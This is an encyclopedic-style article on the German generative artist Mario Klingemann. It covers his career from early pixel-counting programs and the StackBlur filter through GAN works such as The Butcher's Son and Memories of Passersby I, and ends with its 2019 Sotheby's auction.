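# Mario Klingemann (Quasimondo): career and works from early code art to Botto

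## Learning to program and the early code works, 1980s to 2015

Mario Klingemann (born 1970) is a German artist and self-taught programmer who lives in Munich and works online under the name Quasimondo. He makes generative art, in which the artist sets up a system, usually a program, and lets it produce some or all of the work. He is known mostly for his pictures made with neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples by adjusting many numbers called weights. He was an artist in residence at Google's arts lab from 2016 to 2018, and in 2021 he initiated Botto, an AI artist whose output a community selects by vote. By then he had been writing software to make pictures for more than thirty years, for most of that time without neural networks.

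Klingemann's father was an engineer who often brought the latest gadgets home, and his company owned Wang mainframes and huge pen plotters. Klingemann learned BASIC, a simple programming language, on one of these gadgets, a programmable pocket calculator. The next calculator had a tiny built-in pen plotter, and he told Bright in *AI and Neurography* (2018) that people might now call its drawings generative art. By 14 he had saved enough for a Commodore 64, a home computer that could display bitmaps, which are pictures made of a grid of pixels.

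While working with bitmaps, he had what he calls his first "epiphany". If each white pixel is written as 0 and each black one as 1, row by row, the picture becomes a binary number. Every binary number of that length also represents a picture, so a program that counts through them all will eventually show every picture that fits in the grid, including those nobody has ever seen. He wrote that program at 15, around 1985 according to the date he gave Dean in *Artist Mario Klingemann on Artificial Intelligence, Technology and our Future*.

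Klingemann had not yet studied combinatorics at school. A grid of 5 by 5 pixels has 2^25 possible black-and-white pictures, about 34 million, and at sixty pictures a second the program would get through them in six and a half days. At 8 by 8, it would need almost ten billion years. A grid of 17 by 17, smaller than most icons, has 2^289 possible pictures, or about 10^87, which is more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. Nearly all of these pictures are noise. The idea was hopeless as a way of finding pictures, and Klingemann gave it up. The American artist John F. Simon Jr. later based a well-known artwork, *Every Icon*, on the same idea.

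He kept working on the same problem. Every picture already has a number, so the difficulty is finding the few that a person would want to look at. He told Dean that he spent the next thirty years improving his methods for this, and told Bright that he used filters first, then generative algorithms, then neural networks. He gave this account in hindsight, and it makes his career seem more direct than it was.

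Klingemann did not attend university or art school, because in the late 1980s he knew of none that would have let him combine programming with pictures. Quasimondo's *About*, the biography on his website, lists what he did instead. He worked as a junior copywriter at an agency called start advertising from 1991 to 1993, then interned in 1993 at tomato, a design collective in London. He made flyers and posters for the techno scene, and later motion graphics and openers for television shows. In 1997 he co-founded coma]², a collective of media artists. Later he wrote Peacock, an image tool for the online software company Aviary, in which users build pictures by connecting small processing steps called nodes. He also helped found the Munich FabLab, an open workshop with shared tools, and was involved in a few start-ups, hoping to get rich quickly. He told Bright that he eventually realised he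 had been an artist all along, and that unless you tell everybody so, people see the same work as "a nerdy experiment".

### StackBlur

In 2004 Klingemann needed a fast way to blur images that still looked good. He could not find one, so he experimented with making his own, and the result is now used in a good deal of other people's software.

To blur a picture, a program replaces each pixel with an average of itself and its neighbours. A box blur gives every pixel in the average the same weight, which is quick but looks blocky. A Gaussian blur takes its weights from a bell curve, which looks smooth but ran slowly in the versions Klingemann knew. His compromise, StackBlur, uses weights that rise in equal steps to the centre and then fall again. With a radius of two pixels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, and the program divides the weighted total by their sum, 9. If a row of pixels is black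 except for one with a brightness of 90, StackBlur turns that pixel and its neighbours into 10, 20, 30, 20, 10. A box blur of the same width produces five pixels of 18, which keeps the same total brightness but ends abruptly instead of fading out.

StackBlur is fast because little changes when the program moves to the next pixel. A direct calculation would multiply every pixel in range by its weight at each step, which takes 101 multiplications at a radius of 50. In StackBlur, as the window slides right, the centre pixel and those to its left each lose one unit of weight, while those to the right and the incoming pixel each gain one. The program keeps a running total for each side, subtracts the left total from the weighted sum, adds the right total, and divides. In the example, the bright pixel enters with weight 1, rises to 2 and then 3, and falls back through 2 and 1 before it leaves.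 Each step takes the same few additions and subtractions whether the radius is 2 or 200. Quasimondo's *StackBlur (2004-)* describes the weights as a moving stack of colours, or a kind of Tower of Hanoi, hence the name. To blur a whole image, the program runs along the rows and then down the columns.

In the comment at the head of his code, which survives in an Android version by Klingemann and Bouaziz (2012), he wrote that the filter was seven times as fast as his own Gaussian blur. The figure applies only to that comparison. Maxim Shemanarev included the filter in Anti-Grain Geometry, a drawing library that ships with the Python plotting package matplotlib. In the source file, Debian's *agg_blur.h*, Shemanarev credits Klingemann as the inventor and explains his own improvement, which replaces a slow division with a multiplication and a bit shift. flozz's *StackBlur.js* is a version for web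 browsers. OpenCV, a large computer vision library, also has a stackBlur function, and according to its manual, OpenCV's *Image Filtering*, the running time does not grow with the size of the blur.

### Flickeur and Islands of Consciousness

Klingemann made *Flickeur* in January 2006 with Flash, then the usual software for animation in web browsers. Unlike a filter, which needs an existing picture to improve, the program collects its own material. It takes random photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr and edits them into an endless film. Random photographs are much more likely to be interesting than random bitmaps, because somebody thought each of them worth taking.

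The blends, zooms, camera movements and jumps in time are random as well. The way the program stores its material makes the result more than a shuffled slide show. Klingemann, in *Flickeur* (2006), compared it to a looped magnetic tape on which older recordings leave a trace. A new photograph merges with what is already on the loop, and the next one merges with that mixture. This is a feedback loop, in which a system's output becomes its next input. The virtual tape also plays and records both forwards and backwards. Klingemann thought the resulting unscripted stories were sometimes "very suggestive or scary".

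The title *Flickeur* should sound like "voyeur", and the viewer can only watch. The critic Luis Silva also heard "flâneur" in it. In CIAC's *A Botanist for the Web*, he called the piece the legitimate heir of the flâneur, the stroller through nineteenth-century Paris whom Baudelaire took as a model for the modern artist. *Flickeur* moves through pictures that millions of strangers have put online, much as the flâneur wandered through the new boulevards. The comparison fits less well when Silva also gives the program the flâneur's task of understanding what he sees, because it picks photographs at random and understands nothing about them.

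Klingemann's next piece, *Islands of Consciousness* (June 2006), put some order into the choice of photographs. Each should share at least one tag, a keyword that Flickr's users attach to their pictures, with the photograph before it. A picture of a dog on a beach might lead to another beach, then a sunset, then a city. Klingemann noted in *Islands Of Consciousness* (2006) that the film seemed to follow a story, and that it could get stuck on one theme for minutes before moving in an unexpected direction. The Ukrainian composer Oleg Marakov supplied sound samples, which the program strings together at random like notes, and the music steers the images and effects. The tag rule is enough to give the film a rhythm, but it works only because people had already described their photographs in words. That dependence would matter again when Klingemann turned to a collection with no descriptions.

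### Mona Tweeta

Klingemann had been speaking at conferences since 2003, many of them for Flash developers. At one, according to a listener's notes in FITC's *Presenter*, he argued that limitations breed creativity. In the spring of 2009 he worked under a severe one, Twitter's limit of 140 characters per message. Ralph Hauwert, a developer whom reasons.to's *Ralph Hauwert* introduces as a leader in 3D graphics for Flash, had the idea of sending a picture as text within that limit, without a link, and the two made a small competition of it. Klingemann's test picture was the *Mona Lisa*, and he called his result *MonaTweeta II*. He explained the method in a Flickr caption, which a forum user, remus, copied out in full in *140 charachter picture encoding*.

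Klingemann's first trick was to encode the data in Chinese characters. Twitter counted a Chinese character the same as a Latin letter, but it can carry far more information because there are thousands to choose from. Klingemann fit 210 bytes into his 140 characters, which is 12 bits per character, or a choice among 4,096 characters. The resulting tweet looks like Chinese text but means nothing in Chinese.

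Still, 210 bytes is very little. An ordinary colour takes three bytes, so 70 colours would fill the message, enough for a mosaic of 7 by 10 pixels. Triangles with exact corners would run out after eight, and those eight would have no colour. Klingemann spent the bytes like this:

| Content | Bytes |
|---|---|
| A palette of 8 colours | 24 |
| The proportions of the picture | 1 |
| 61 points, each with two bytes for its position and one for its colour | 183 |

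Choosing one of eight colours takes three bits, which leaves five bits of each colour byte unused. Klingemann used three of them to choose a second colour and the other two to set the mixture, from an eighth to a half. Swapping the two colours gives the mixtures above a half, and mixing a colour with itself gives the pure colour. He estimated that this gave him about 256 shades, though only 204 are distinct.

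The receiving program draws a Voronoi diagram, which gives every spot in the picture the colour of the nearest of the 61 points. This divides the picture into 61 polygons of flat colour. Their edges depend only on the positions of the points, so no bytes are needed to store outlines.

Klingemann used an evolutionary search to decide where to put the points. The program scatters the points, gives each the closest available shade, draws the picture and measures how far its pixels are from the original. Then it copies the string of bytes, changes a few at random and draws again. If the copy comes closer to the painting, it replaces its parent. Most of the improvement comes in the first few minutes. This is the blind search of 1985 with a score added, which makes a hopeless method practical. But the score depends on a comparison with the *Mona Lisa*, so the program can approach a known picture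 but can't identify a good new one.

The press liked Klingemann's tweeted Mona Lisa. ArtsJournal's *Twitter The Mona Lisa (And Watch It Turn Cubist)* (2009) repeated the claim that Picasso would have loved it, and in *Make* magazine Branwyn's *Tweeting the Mona Lisa* called Klingemann a "crazy bugger". Programmers admired how little data it used. In *Mona Tweeta* (2009), Batchelder recalled one of his first jobs, at a company that made Atari 2600 games, where everything that changed during a game had to fit in 256 bytes.

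The problem also became an open contest that year, the Twitter image compression challenge. People usually trace it to Klingemann's tweet, though Parabola Research's *HEVC over Twitter* (2013) describes the contest without mentioning him. By the paper's figures, 140 characters drawn from the 20,902 in the main block of Chinese characters can hold about 251 bytes, a fifth more than his 210. In 2013 the company compressed the *Mona Lisa* to 247 bytes with HEVC, a new video compression standard, and judged the result clearly better than that of img2twit, one of the strongest entries in the contest.

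### The Order of Things

In December 2013 the British Library put more than a million pictures on Flickr for anyone to use. They came from books of the 17th to 19th centuries that Microsoft had digitised. A program had cut the pictures out of the pages, and the library's curator McGregor recalls in *British Library & Flickr Commons* that the library knew which book and page each one came from but had no record of what it showed. Looking at them all, at one a second, would take a person eleven and a half days without sleep. In the British Library's *A million first steps* (2013), the staff asked for inventive ways to find and display the pictures.

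Klingemann, who calls himself an "obsessive compulsive orderer", was drawn to the images partly because he could be the first to see them. He would find a Victorian illustration with only one view on Flickr, his own. He described his method at the library on 18 December 2014, in a talk recorded in an audience member's live notes, *Curious Images* (2014). His software reduced each picture to 127 numbers, so that he could find similar pictures by looking for similar numbers. He then sorted a sample by hand into Windows folders, one for each subject, and used them to train a classifier.

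The classifier was a random forest, an older kind of machine learning than the neural networks he took up later. It consists of many decision trees, each of which applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the numbers (is the 40th above a certain value?) to reach a label. The majority label becomes the forest's result. Klingemann fed it pictures he had not sorted, checked its suggestions, and added the confirmed tags to the library's Flickr pages. OpenGLAM's *The Crusade for Curious Images* (2014) describes a process in which people sort pictures, machines extend the sorting to the whole collection, and people check the machines' work. The checking mattered because a few wrong pictures in a training folder caused trouble later.

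By the time of the talk he had found some 20,000 maps this way. He had also collected images of other things that caught his eye, such as crystals, skulls and open doors, and made new pictures from them. One shows "44 Gentlemen who look like 44". He told Vice, in *Artist “Obsessively Orders” 1053 Emojis*, that the grids of similar images he was publishing were a side effect of his sorting tools, and that in the long run he wanted to build bots that create on their own.

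McGregor remembers that when Klingemann had added around 30,000 tags, the library noticed another user with about 45,000. The staff assumed this was a second algorithm, but it was one person, confined to bed, who had typed every tag by hand and had even matched biblical scenes to the passages they illustrate. Klingemann's classifier could spot a ship or a map but could not have made those matches. Its advantage was that it could cover many images. Others later extended the approach, including Digital Humanities Now's *SherlockNet*, which set out to sort every picture in the collection into one of twelve categories and reported an accuracy above 80 per cent.

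Klingemann called the project *The Order of Things*. It won the creative and artistic prize in the first British Library Labs Awards, which the library presented at a symposium on 2 November 2015 (British Library, 2015). Klingemann's website dates the award to 2016, but the library's notice, published ten days after the symposium, is better evidence. *Mario Klingemann*, a biography from ZKM, the media-art centre in Karlsruhe, also gives 2015.

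## The Google residency and The Butcher's Son, 2016 to 2018

### DeepDream

Klingemann had used machine learning to sort pictures for *The Order of Things*. DeepDream, which the Google engineer Alex Mordvintsev wrote in May 2015, led him to make pictures with neural networks. Mordvintsev told Bailey (2019), in *DeepDream Creator Unveils Very First Images After Three Years*, that he had woken from a nightmare and at two in the morning tried an experiment he had long had in mind. He used a network that recognised objects in photographs to try to add detail to a photograph, but the detail it added was not the kind he expected.

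Such a network responds to patterns it has learned, such as the shape of an eye. DeepDream takes a photograph, finds the patterns that the network responds to, even faintly, and alters the pixels a little to strengthen the response. It then repeats the process on the altered photograph, which makes this another feedback loop. After enough rounds, a smudge that slightly resembled an eye becomes an eye. Very often it was a dog's eye, because the network had learned from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs with 120 categories for dog breeds.

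Klingemann remembers seeing a picture of a strange creature on Reddit before anyone knew where it came from. A few weeks later, Google released the DeepDream code. To use it, he had to drop his prejudices against the programming language Python and install Caffe, the software DeepDream ran on, which he found very painful. He then looked for ways out of what he calls "PuppySlug territory". One was to train his own networks. A model he trained on album covers had a category for skulls, and with it DeepDream tended to turn any face into a skull. He also switched off some of the signals inside the network, a method he called "neural lobotomy", and got interesting textures.

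In February 2016 the San Francisco arts foundation Gray Area and Google held an exhibition and auction of such pictures by ten artists and engineers. Klingemann's *Parting From You Now* was a sepia tangle of eyes and jawlines that probably began as a photograph of a woman's face. He also showed a print described in Google Arts & Culture's *Plexus Ex Machina*. The auction raised almost $98,000, which Gray Area said went towards supporting young artists who work with technology.

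By then anybody could make a DeepDream picture with an app, and Bailey thought the style had turned into kitsch within months. Klingemann has avoided that risk with his own work. In *The Pixels Themselves*, a 2018 interview in The Quietus, he said he shares neither his models nor his training pictures, because people stop appreciating a trick once they can do it themselves.

### X Degrees of Separation

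Klingemann's work with the British Library's pictures led Google's cultural institute in Paris, later Google Arts & Culture, to invite him to be an artist in residence. According to Bright, the post was part-time and began in early 2016, and Quasimondo's *About* gives 2018 as its end. In *Machimaginarium* (2017), a talk he gave in Düsseldorf that May, Klingemann said the institute's database held more than seven million cultural artefacts. His task was to find new ways for people to discover things in it. Other artist-programmers worked with the institute's Paris lab at the time, including Cyril Diagne, who helped build a map that laid out hundreds of thousands of artworks as a 3D landscape.

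Klingemann's main project there was *X Degrees of Separation*, credited to him and Doury (Klingemann and Doury, 2018). Google put it online on 15 November 2016. The title refers to the idea that a few friends of friends connect any two people on Earth. Henry (2016) explained in a launch post, *Experimenting at the crossroads of Machine Learning and arts*, that the user picks any two artworks and the program finds a chain of similar works between them.

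Klingemann connected the works only by how they look, ignoring easier links in the museums' records, such as a shared painter or period. As with the British Library's pictures, he worked from a list of numbers for each image, this time 128 of them from the network behind Google's image search. He treated the numbers as coordinates, so that works that look alike lie close together. The program then plans a route along the links between works, much as a driver plans one from Düsseldorf to Berlin. This lets it connect works that are far apart through a series of short steps.

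A critic for Artnet News asked for a route from Raphael's *Madonna in the Meadow* to a 2013 "sound suit" by the American artist Nick Cave. The chain ran like this:

1. Raphael, *Madonna in the Meadow*
2. Giulio Romano, a Madonna and Child
3. Lucas Cranach, a Pietà
4. Eliot Porter, a picture of crab legs
5. Wangechi Mutu, a painted bust made of amoeba-like forms
6. Nick Cave, the sound suit

The early links are all pictures of religious figures, but the later ones are not. Each picture is described by 128 numbers, so two pictures can be close for many reasons. One step may connect similar faces, and the next only similar shapes. Klingemann liked this. He said people usually know the works at both ends and might find something in between that they would never have looked for.

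The critic enjoyed the leaps but complained that Google's experiments seemed to reduce art history "to surface". He compared them with the panels on which the art historian Aby Warburg arranged close to 1,000 reproductions in the 1920s. Warburg's sequences were just as odd, but he meant them to trace how deep human experiences recur in art. The objection is fair if *X Degrees* is judged as art history, since the program gives no reason why crab legs should follow a Pietà. It matters less if the aim is to get someone to look at Porter's photograph at all. The Ars Electronica festival in Linz showed the project as an installation in 2017.

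Klingemann also used distances between pictures to look for novelty. His Twitter bot, The Noveltist, followed more than 1,000 accounts and retweeted only the images that differed enough from everything it had already processed. It kept retweeting puppies because the network he used had learned to separate so many kinds of animal that two breeds of dog lay further apart in its coordinates than a mobile phone and a flower. The dogs in DeepDream images had a similar cause. These distances depend on what the network learned to distinguish from its training pictures, so they may not match what a person finds new.

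### GANs and neurography

*X Degrees* could only find existing pictures. Klingemann also wanted to know what lay in the empty areas between them, so he needed networks that could produce a picture for any point he chose in their latent space. A network's latent space is the set of internal coordinates in which it places what it has learned, with similar things close together.

From 2017 he worked mostly with generative adversarial networks, or GANs, which the researcher Ian Goodfellow introduced in 2014. A GAN consists of two networks, one that generates images and one that learns to tell them from real ones. Klingemann compares them to a forger of Picassos and a detective. Whenever the detective catches a fake, the forging network's weights change so that its next fake will be harder to spot, and the detective improves in turn. Eventually the forger can produce convincing pictures that are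 not copies of any single Picasso.

The GAN he relied on most was pix2pix, which Phillip Isola and colleagues published in 2016. It learns from pairs of images, an input and the desired output, such as an outline of a handbag and a picture of the bag. Klingemann tried pairing blurred pictures with their sharp originals, thinking of the film scene in which somebody says "enhance" and a murderer's face appears. But a blurred picture has lost most of its information, so the network has to make up the details. It could fill in an eye that was originally only about 16 by 16 pixels. Klingemann called the result "transhancement" and was fond of its flaws, which looked to him like something between paint and digital noise.

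Klingemann calls the whole practice neurography, short for "neuro-photography". He goes into a latent space and brings back images, much as a photographer goes out into the world and frames what is there. Unlike a photographer, he can also change the world he visits by choosing the training pictures. He told Bright that each new model is a new universe with its own rules.

To choose images, Klingemann built a tool that works like the dating app Tinder, where he swipes right for yes and left for no. He first used this method to prepare training data. To teach a network to recognise the ornate initials in the British Library's books, he had it suggest a letter for each picture and swiped to confirm or reject it. He once thought that a picture the network had labelled as a B showed a ruin, but when he checked the original page, he found that it was a B.

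He later used swiping to sort through the pictures his networks made, at a rate of a few thousand an hour, as he told Elliott (2017) in *AI through the Technologist's Eye*. At 2,000 an hour, he has less than two seconds for each. In his Düsseldorf talk he said he was not sure whether he was the creator or "more the curator". A year later he told The Quietus that the artist becomes the machine's curator and does the detective's job in a GAN. But in the same interview he said that if he had to pick one thing as the art, he would pick the trained model and the software around it. On that view, the pictures he selects are mainly samples of what the model can do.

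### Alternative Face

On 4 February 2017 Klingemann published *Alternative Face v1.1*, a video in which the French singer Françoise Hardy, looking about 20, speaks with the voice of Kellyanne Conway, an adviser to President Trump. The audio is from Conway's television interview of 22 January, in which she defended false White House claims about the size of the inauguration crowd as "alternative facts".

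Klingemann explained the method in Alphr's *Alternative Face* (2017). He took seven of Hardy's old music clips and had software mark 68 points on her face, around features such as the eyes, nose and mouth. This gave him about 20,000 pairs of face markers and video frames. In three days on a "decent gamer PC", pix2pix learned to rebuild the frame from the markers. He then fed in markers from Conway's interview, and the network produced pictures of Hardy with her mouth in the same positions as Conway's. Pix2pix's developers had designed it for still images, and Klingemann believes he was among the first to use it for video.

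Klingemann wanted a generator of surprising faces as raw material for other pictures and had not set out to make a political work. When he trained it on many people it produced a bland average, so he switched to one. He chose Hardy for her looks and because old clips have long close-ups and few cuts. Black-and-white footage also gives the network only a third as much to learn. Conway was the crassest contrast to her he could imagine. He apologised to Hardy for "abusing her face" and said he would have used another face if he had had one ready.

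Klingemann accompanied the finished clip with a warning, telling Alphr that the age of alternative facts was also the start of an era in which "you cannot trust anymore in what you see". If one person could do this in a few days, he said, people with money who want to steer public opinion could probably do far more. He expected that everyone would end up with a personal truth shared with their own group, and that conflict between the groups would grow. In February 2018 he told Bright that the video was a "coarse warning signal". He said he wanted to give people a kind of vaccination, because they tend to believe what they see and technology for lying develops faster than their ability to detect it.

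The Economist's *Fake news evolves* (2017) discussed the warning that July. It described the clip as wobbly and pixelated, well below what a competent effects studio could do, but noted that a desktop computer had produced it automatically. Goodfellow thought very plausible YouTube fakes might be possible within three years. Some of the harm came sooner, and by early 2018 Klingemann could point to a flood of fake pornographic videos made with software that no longer required much skill.

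Klingemann likes to compare artists to canaries in a coal mine. He argues that an artist who works with new technology every day may notice earlier than others what it will do to people. The comparison leaves out that he was also helping to develop the technique. He was more direct about this with The Quietus, saying that he does not start with a danger he wants to expose and sees it only once the model works. He reasons that if he can do something, people with more money and fewer scruples will misuse it.

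### The Butcher's Son

In 2017 Klingemann moved from faces to whole bodies. The best-known result is *The Butcher's Son*, a still image of a human figure with a disfigured face and blurred, half-coherent flesh. It belongs to a series that Elliott calls "Pose-to-Picture".

Klingemann needed full-length photographs of people for training. He collected them from the blogging site Tumblr, and most were pornographic, because those show the full figure. Another neural network found the pose in each photograph and drew it as a stick figure. InsideHook reports 150,000 nude poses, while Klingemann mentioned about 100,000 poses in his Düsseldorf talk. A GAN learned from the pairs of stick figures and photographs to produce a body for any pose.

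Klingemann (2018), in *Gold Award Winner 2018*, describes how he made the picture itself:

1. A program generates a random stick figure.
2. The first GAN turns it into a small, painterly "proto-image".
3. Another GAN enlarges this in several steps and adds details and textures, which is the transhancement he had developed earlier.
4. Klingemann picks the image that speaks to him most from thousands of variations.

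Klingemann says that a machine generated the picture "entirely", and that he controlled the process indirectly through the training pictures, the model's settings and the final choice. Both claims are true if "generated" means only making the pixels.

Many viewers thought of Francis Bacon, the painter of twisted, fleshy figures, though Klingemann had no Bacons among his training pictures. In 2025 Estorick, the editor of the digital art magazine *Right Click Save*, relayed Klingemann's explanation, which concerned the similar series *Chicken or Beef* (2018). The model had learned from pornography and was still bad at realism, so it produced a lot of misshapen skin, and viewers read torment into it. This explains the thousands of variations better than it explains why he chose this one. He has described his own taste as nostalgic and "almost conservative", and says he likes certain colour schemes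 and compositions. *The Butcher's Son* satisfied that taste. For *Chicken or Beef*, according to Verse's *Chicken or Beef (2018)*, he increased the distortion by feeding in impossible poses, some with extra limbs.

*The Butcher's Son* won the Gold Award of the 2018 Lumen Prize, a competition for art made with technology. The prize's announcement includes Klingemann's description of the method but not the judges' reasons. The Lumen Prize's *2018 Winners* (2018) lists the Gold Award separately from the prize for artificial intelligence, which went to Cesar & Lois for a work with living slime mould. Mark Lyons won the award for still images with another neural-network picture, made with DeepDream.

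### Neural Glitch

As GANs began producing more realistic images, Klingemann started to damage his on purpose. In *Neural Glitch / Mistaken Identity*, Klingemann (2018) dates the technique to April 2018. He takes a fully trained GAN and randomly alters, deletes or swaps some of its weights. The technique is a more thorough version of the "neural lobotomy" he had tried on DeepDream.

An ordinary glitch in an image file corrupts the pixels, producing stripes or blocks of the wrong colour. Changing a network's weights can also disrupt how it represents what the picture shows. Some layers of an image network process edges and textures, while others process larger features such as eyes and noses. Depending on which weights are changed, the skin may come out wrong, or the network may process one part of a face as another.

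Klingemann often runs several GANs in a row. One finds the markers in a face, another paints a face from markers, and a third adds detail. If he damages an early one, the later ones still work normally, but on faulty input. He says they try to "heal" the accident, and he calls the surreal results "Neurealism". Different glitches can make the same face look very different, but all faces sent through the same damaged chain share a style and the same mistakes. The damage is random, but Klingemann can save a version he likes and reuse it. "Happy accidents are nice," he told The Quietus, "but I like to have control even over the accidents!" In October 2018 he showed the first major result, three videos of almost two hours each called *Mistaken Identity*, at a festival at ZKM in Karlsruhe. In a later note, printed in Le Random's *Neural Glitch*, he describes the look as almost unique to a short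 phase in the development of these networks.

### Making himself redundant

Klingemann wrote that some of the glitched networks' mistakes could pass for glimpses of "autonomous creativity". According to his biography for the Düsseldorf conference in May 2017, his long-term goal was to make himself redundant by programming and training machines that create art on their own.

In the talk he answered the usual objection that a machine only creates what people have taught it. He showed a made-up page from a children's book in which Peter says this about a computer, and his mother replies, "So do you." Klingemann argued that people, too, only combine and extend what others made before them. If he is right, learning from existing pictures does not disqualify a machine from being creative. But a machine that replaced him would also have to choose which combinations to keep, and in his own work with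 GANs he was still doing that himself, one swipe at a time. He ended by telling the audience not to worry yet, since people could still do a lot of the steering.

He still held this view in 2018, when he told The Quietus that he was trying to build a "creation machine" that would constantly evolve, and to prove that humans are not special. He thought the machine still could not understand or tell stories, and that this would take a technical breakthrough. He nevertheless stopped selecting the images himself in *Memories of Passersby I* (2018), an installation that generates new portraits for as long as it runs.

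## Installations, museum shows and the Sotheby's sale, 2018 to 2020

### 79530 Self-Portraits

If nobody selects the pictures, the system has to keep producing new ones without getting stuck. Klingemann showed such a system in London in June 2018 under the title *79530 Self-Portraits*. He had trained three GANs on thousands of old-master portraits from European collections and joined them in a closed chain with a camera. According to Ars Electronica's *79530 Self Portraits*, each network has one job:

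1. The first finds every face in an image and maps its features.
2. The second turns the map into a portrait.
3. The third adds detail and texture.

The result then goes back to the first network, mixed with a varying amount of live video of Klingemann. This feedback loop resembles the tape in *Flickeur*, but *Flickeur* only blended photographs, while these networks make a new version of the picture in every round.

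If the loop starts with random noise, the first network, which can detect only faces, marks eyes and a mouth in it. The second network paints a face around those marks, so the first has an actual face to detect in the next round. The faces keep changing because both networks make small mistakes. Without mistakes, the new portrait would produce the same map as before, and that map would produce the same portrait. Instead, an eye shifts a little each round until the portrait shows a different person. Klingemann's movements in front of the camera disturb the markers further. A loop can still get stuck on a picture that its own mistakes happen to reproduce, but this one keeps changing.

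The loop also exaggerates the biases in its training pictures. Any input, including live video of a 21st-century man, tends to come out looking like someone in an old European painting.

### Memories of Passersby I

*Memories of Passersby I*, from the same year, has no camera and takes no outside input now that Klingemann has trained its networks. A computer in a chestnut cabinet makes a new portrait every few seconds for each of two screens, one showing women and the other men, and each face blends into the next. In Kunitz's *El retrato infinito*, Klingemann compares this to walking down a busy street, where you notice a face and soon forget it.

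He spent about three months on the piece, with support from Colección SOLO, a private art collection in Madrid. He trained the networks on 10,000 portraits, which the auction house Sotheby's dates to the 17th to 19th centuries. The loop works much like the one in *79530 Self-Portraits*, and Klingemann told Kunitz that the networks' mistakes make the next portrait impossible to predict.

A carpenter in Madrid built the cabinet, whose design borrows from 1960s Scandinavian furniture and early radios and televisions. Klingemann called it a Trojan horse. He wanted it to look harmless enough that people would take a powerful machine into their homes, where it would have, as he told Dean, "access to someone's power outlet".

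He also told Dean that the cabinet and the computer are "just a vessel". The work of art is the algorithms and trained networks inside, which nobody can observe directly. He had said much the same about his models in 2018, when he was still choosing individual pictures to show. A buyer of *Memories* gets a system that makes portraits rather than a particular portrait. He told Vincent (2019), in *A never-ending stream of AI art goes up for auction*, that it felt "almost wrong to just pick a single thing" from the output, and that seeing the system at work was more magical.

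Klingemann's taste still shapes what appears in *Memories of Passersby I*, but he made his selections before the machine produced its pictures rather than afterwards. He chose the paintings and, according to Sotheby's catalogue entry, used a Tinder-like program to teach the system his preferences, which owe something to Surrealists such as Max Ernst.

Sotheby's called the machine a "self-contained creative agent" and invited viewers to watch an AI brain "think". Klingemann, however, told Dean he would not go as far as to call it an intelligent entity, and that AI was no more his collaborator than a hammer or a piano would be. But in February 2019 he told Verbist, in *Instruments of Creation or Can Artificial Intelligence Replace Human?*, that his long-term goal was to find out how much autonomy he could give a machine and how far he could remove himself. In the same interview, less than three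 weeks after Sotheby's had mentioned Francis Bacon in its press release, he complained that people kept telling him his work reminded them of Bacon.

The auction house also promised that no image would ever be repeated. This is probably true in practice, but it guarantees little, because a portrait that differs from an earlier one by a single pixel is technically new. Klingemann's 1985 counting program would not have repeated a picture either until it had shown them all, and nearly all of them were noise. Klingemann himself asked Kunitz whether people would still find the portraits surprising after a while or get bored. In *AI needs us*, a 2020 interview, he told Maas that the system "feeds on us," and Maas reports that without new input it will at some point stop making new combinations.

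### The sale of 6 March 2019

Sotheby's offered *Memories of Passersby I* in London on 6 March 2019, as an early lot in a day sale of contemporary art. It was the second copy in an edition of three. The catalogue lists an owner who had acquired it directly from Klingemann, so he was not the seller. According to artnet News, bidding opened at £20,000 and an online bidder won at a hammer price of £32,000. Buyer's fees brought the total to £40,000.

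artnet News called the sale "something of an anticlimax". Alemoru (2019) was blunter in Dazed, under the headline *AI artwork flops at auction, robot apocalypse not here yet*. But Sotheby's had estimated £30,000 to £40,000, and the hammer price was within that range, if near the bottom. The result looked poor because journalists compared it with a sale at Christie's in New York less than five months earlier. Cohn (2018), in *AI Art at Christie's Sells for $432,500*, reported the figures for that one.

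| | Christie's, 25 October 2018 | Sotheby's, 6 March 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Work | *Edmond de Belamy*, a print on canvas | *Memories of Passersby I*, a computer with two screens |
| Estimate | $7,000 to $10,000 | £30,000 to £40,000 |
| Hammer price | $350,000 | £32,000 |
| Price with fees | $432,500 | £40,000 ($51,012) |
| Length of bidding | Just under seven minutes | Just over one minute |

The Christie's picture was by Obvious, a collective of three young Frenchmen. They had trained a GAN on 15,000 portraits, picked one of its outputs, printed it and put it in a gilt frame. It had a mathematical formula in place of a signature. Much of the code came from Robbie Barrat, a 19-year-old artist who had put his work online for anyone to use. Obvious acknowledged using his code but said they had modified it.

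Klingemann compared the portrait to a "connect-the-dots children's painting" and called it "horrible art from an aesthetic standpoint", in remarks to two newspapers collected in Smithsonian Magazine's *Christie's Is First to Sell Art Made by Artificial Intelligence*. He said artists have to put some work into these tools and make their own mark with them. Shaw reports in *Fool the Discriminator* that Klingemann also wondered why Obvious had not declared the portrait an "AI-readymade" and given the world "the first digital Duchamp".

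These two criticisms are hard to reconcile. Marcel Duchamp's most famous readymade was a urinal he signed with a false name, and it took him very little work. If Obvious could have rescued the portrait by calling it a readymade, then it lacked an idea, and more work on the code or the picture was not the only way to fix it. Shaw answers that Obvious, unlike Duchamp, were not trying to provoke anyone.

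The high price may have had more to do with the picture being first than with the picture itself. Dazed reported that two later works by Obvious, made with a very similar technique, sold for only $13,000 and $20,000. *Memories of Passersby I* sold for more than the two combined.

Christie's had been first only among the big auction houses. In February 2016, Gray Area had held its DeepDream auction, which included Klingemann's work. In artnet News's *How Christie's So-Called 'AI-Generated' Art Sale Proves That Records Can Distort History*, a columnist describes raising this with people in the art business, who all replied, more or less, that it had been just a nonprofit benefit. The columnist thought this let the market leaders decide what counts as history. Sotheby's also left out the Gray Area auction in its press release, which survives as findart.cc's *Groundbreaking AI Artwork to be Offered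 at Auction for the First Time* (2019). The release presented *Memories* as only the second AI artwork ever to reach the market and the sale as Klingemann's auction debut.

This was the first AI work that Sotheby's sold and, according to artnet News, the first sold at any auction in Europe, but it was not the first sold at auction anywhere. Vincent counted it as the second at a major auction house. Sotheby's also claimed in *The Hypnotic Allure of the AI Art Generator* that it was the first "self-contained, generative work of AI ever to appear on the market". That seems right for auctions, because the earlier lots were finished pictures, but it is too broad for the market as a whole, because the seller had already acquired this copy from Klingemann.

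Klingemann told Kunitz that the sale brought him attention from the contemporary art world and gave him the confidence to make works such as *Uncanny Mirror* and *Appropriate Response*. This can only be true of *Appropriate Response*, because he had already shown *Uncanny Mirror* at a biennale in Seoul in September 2018, six months before the sale.

### Circuit Training

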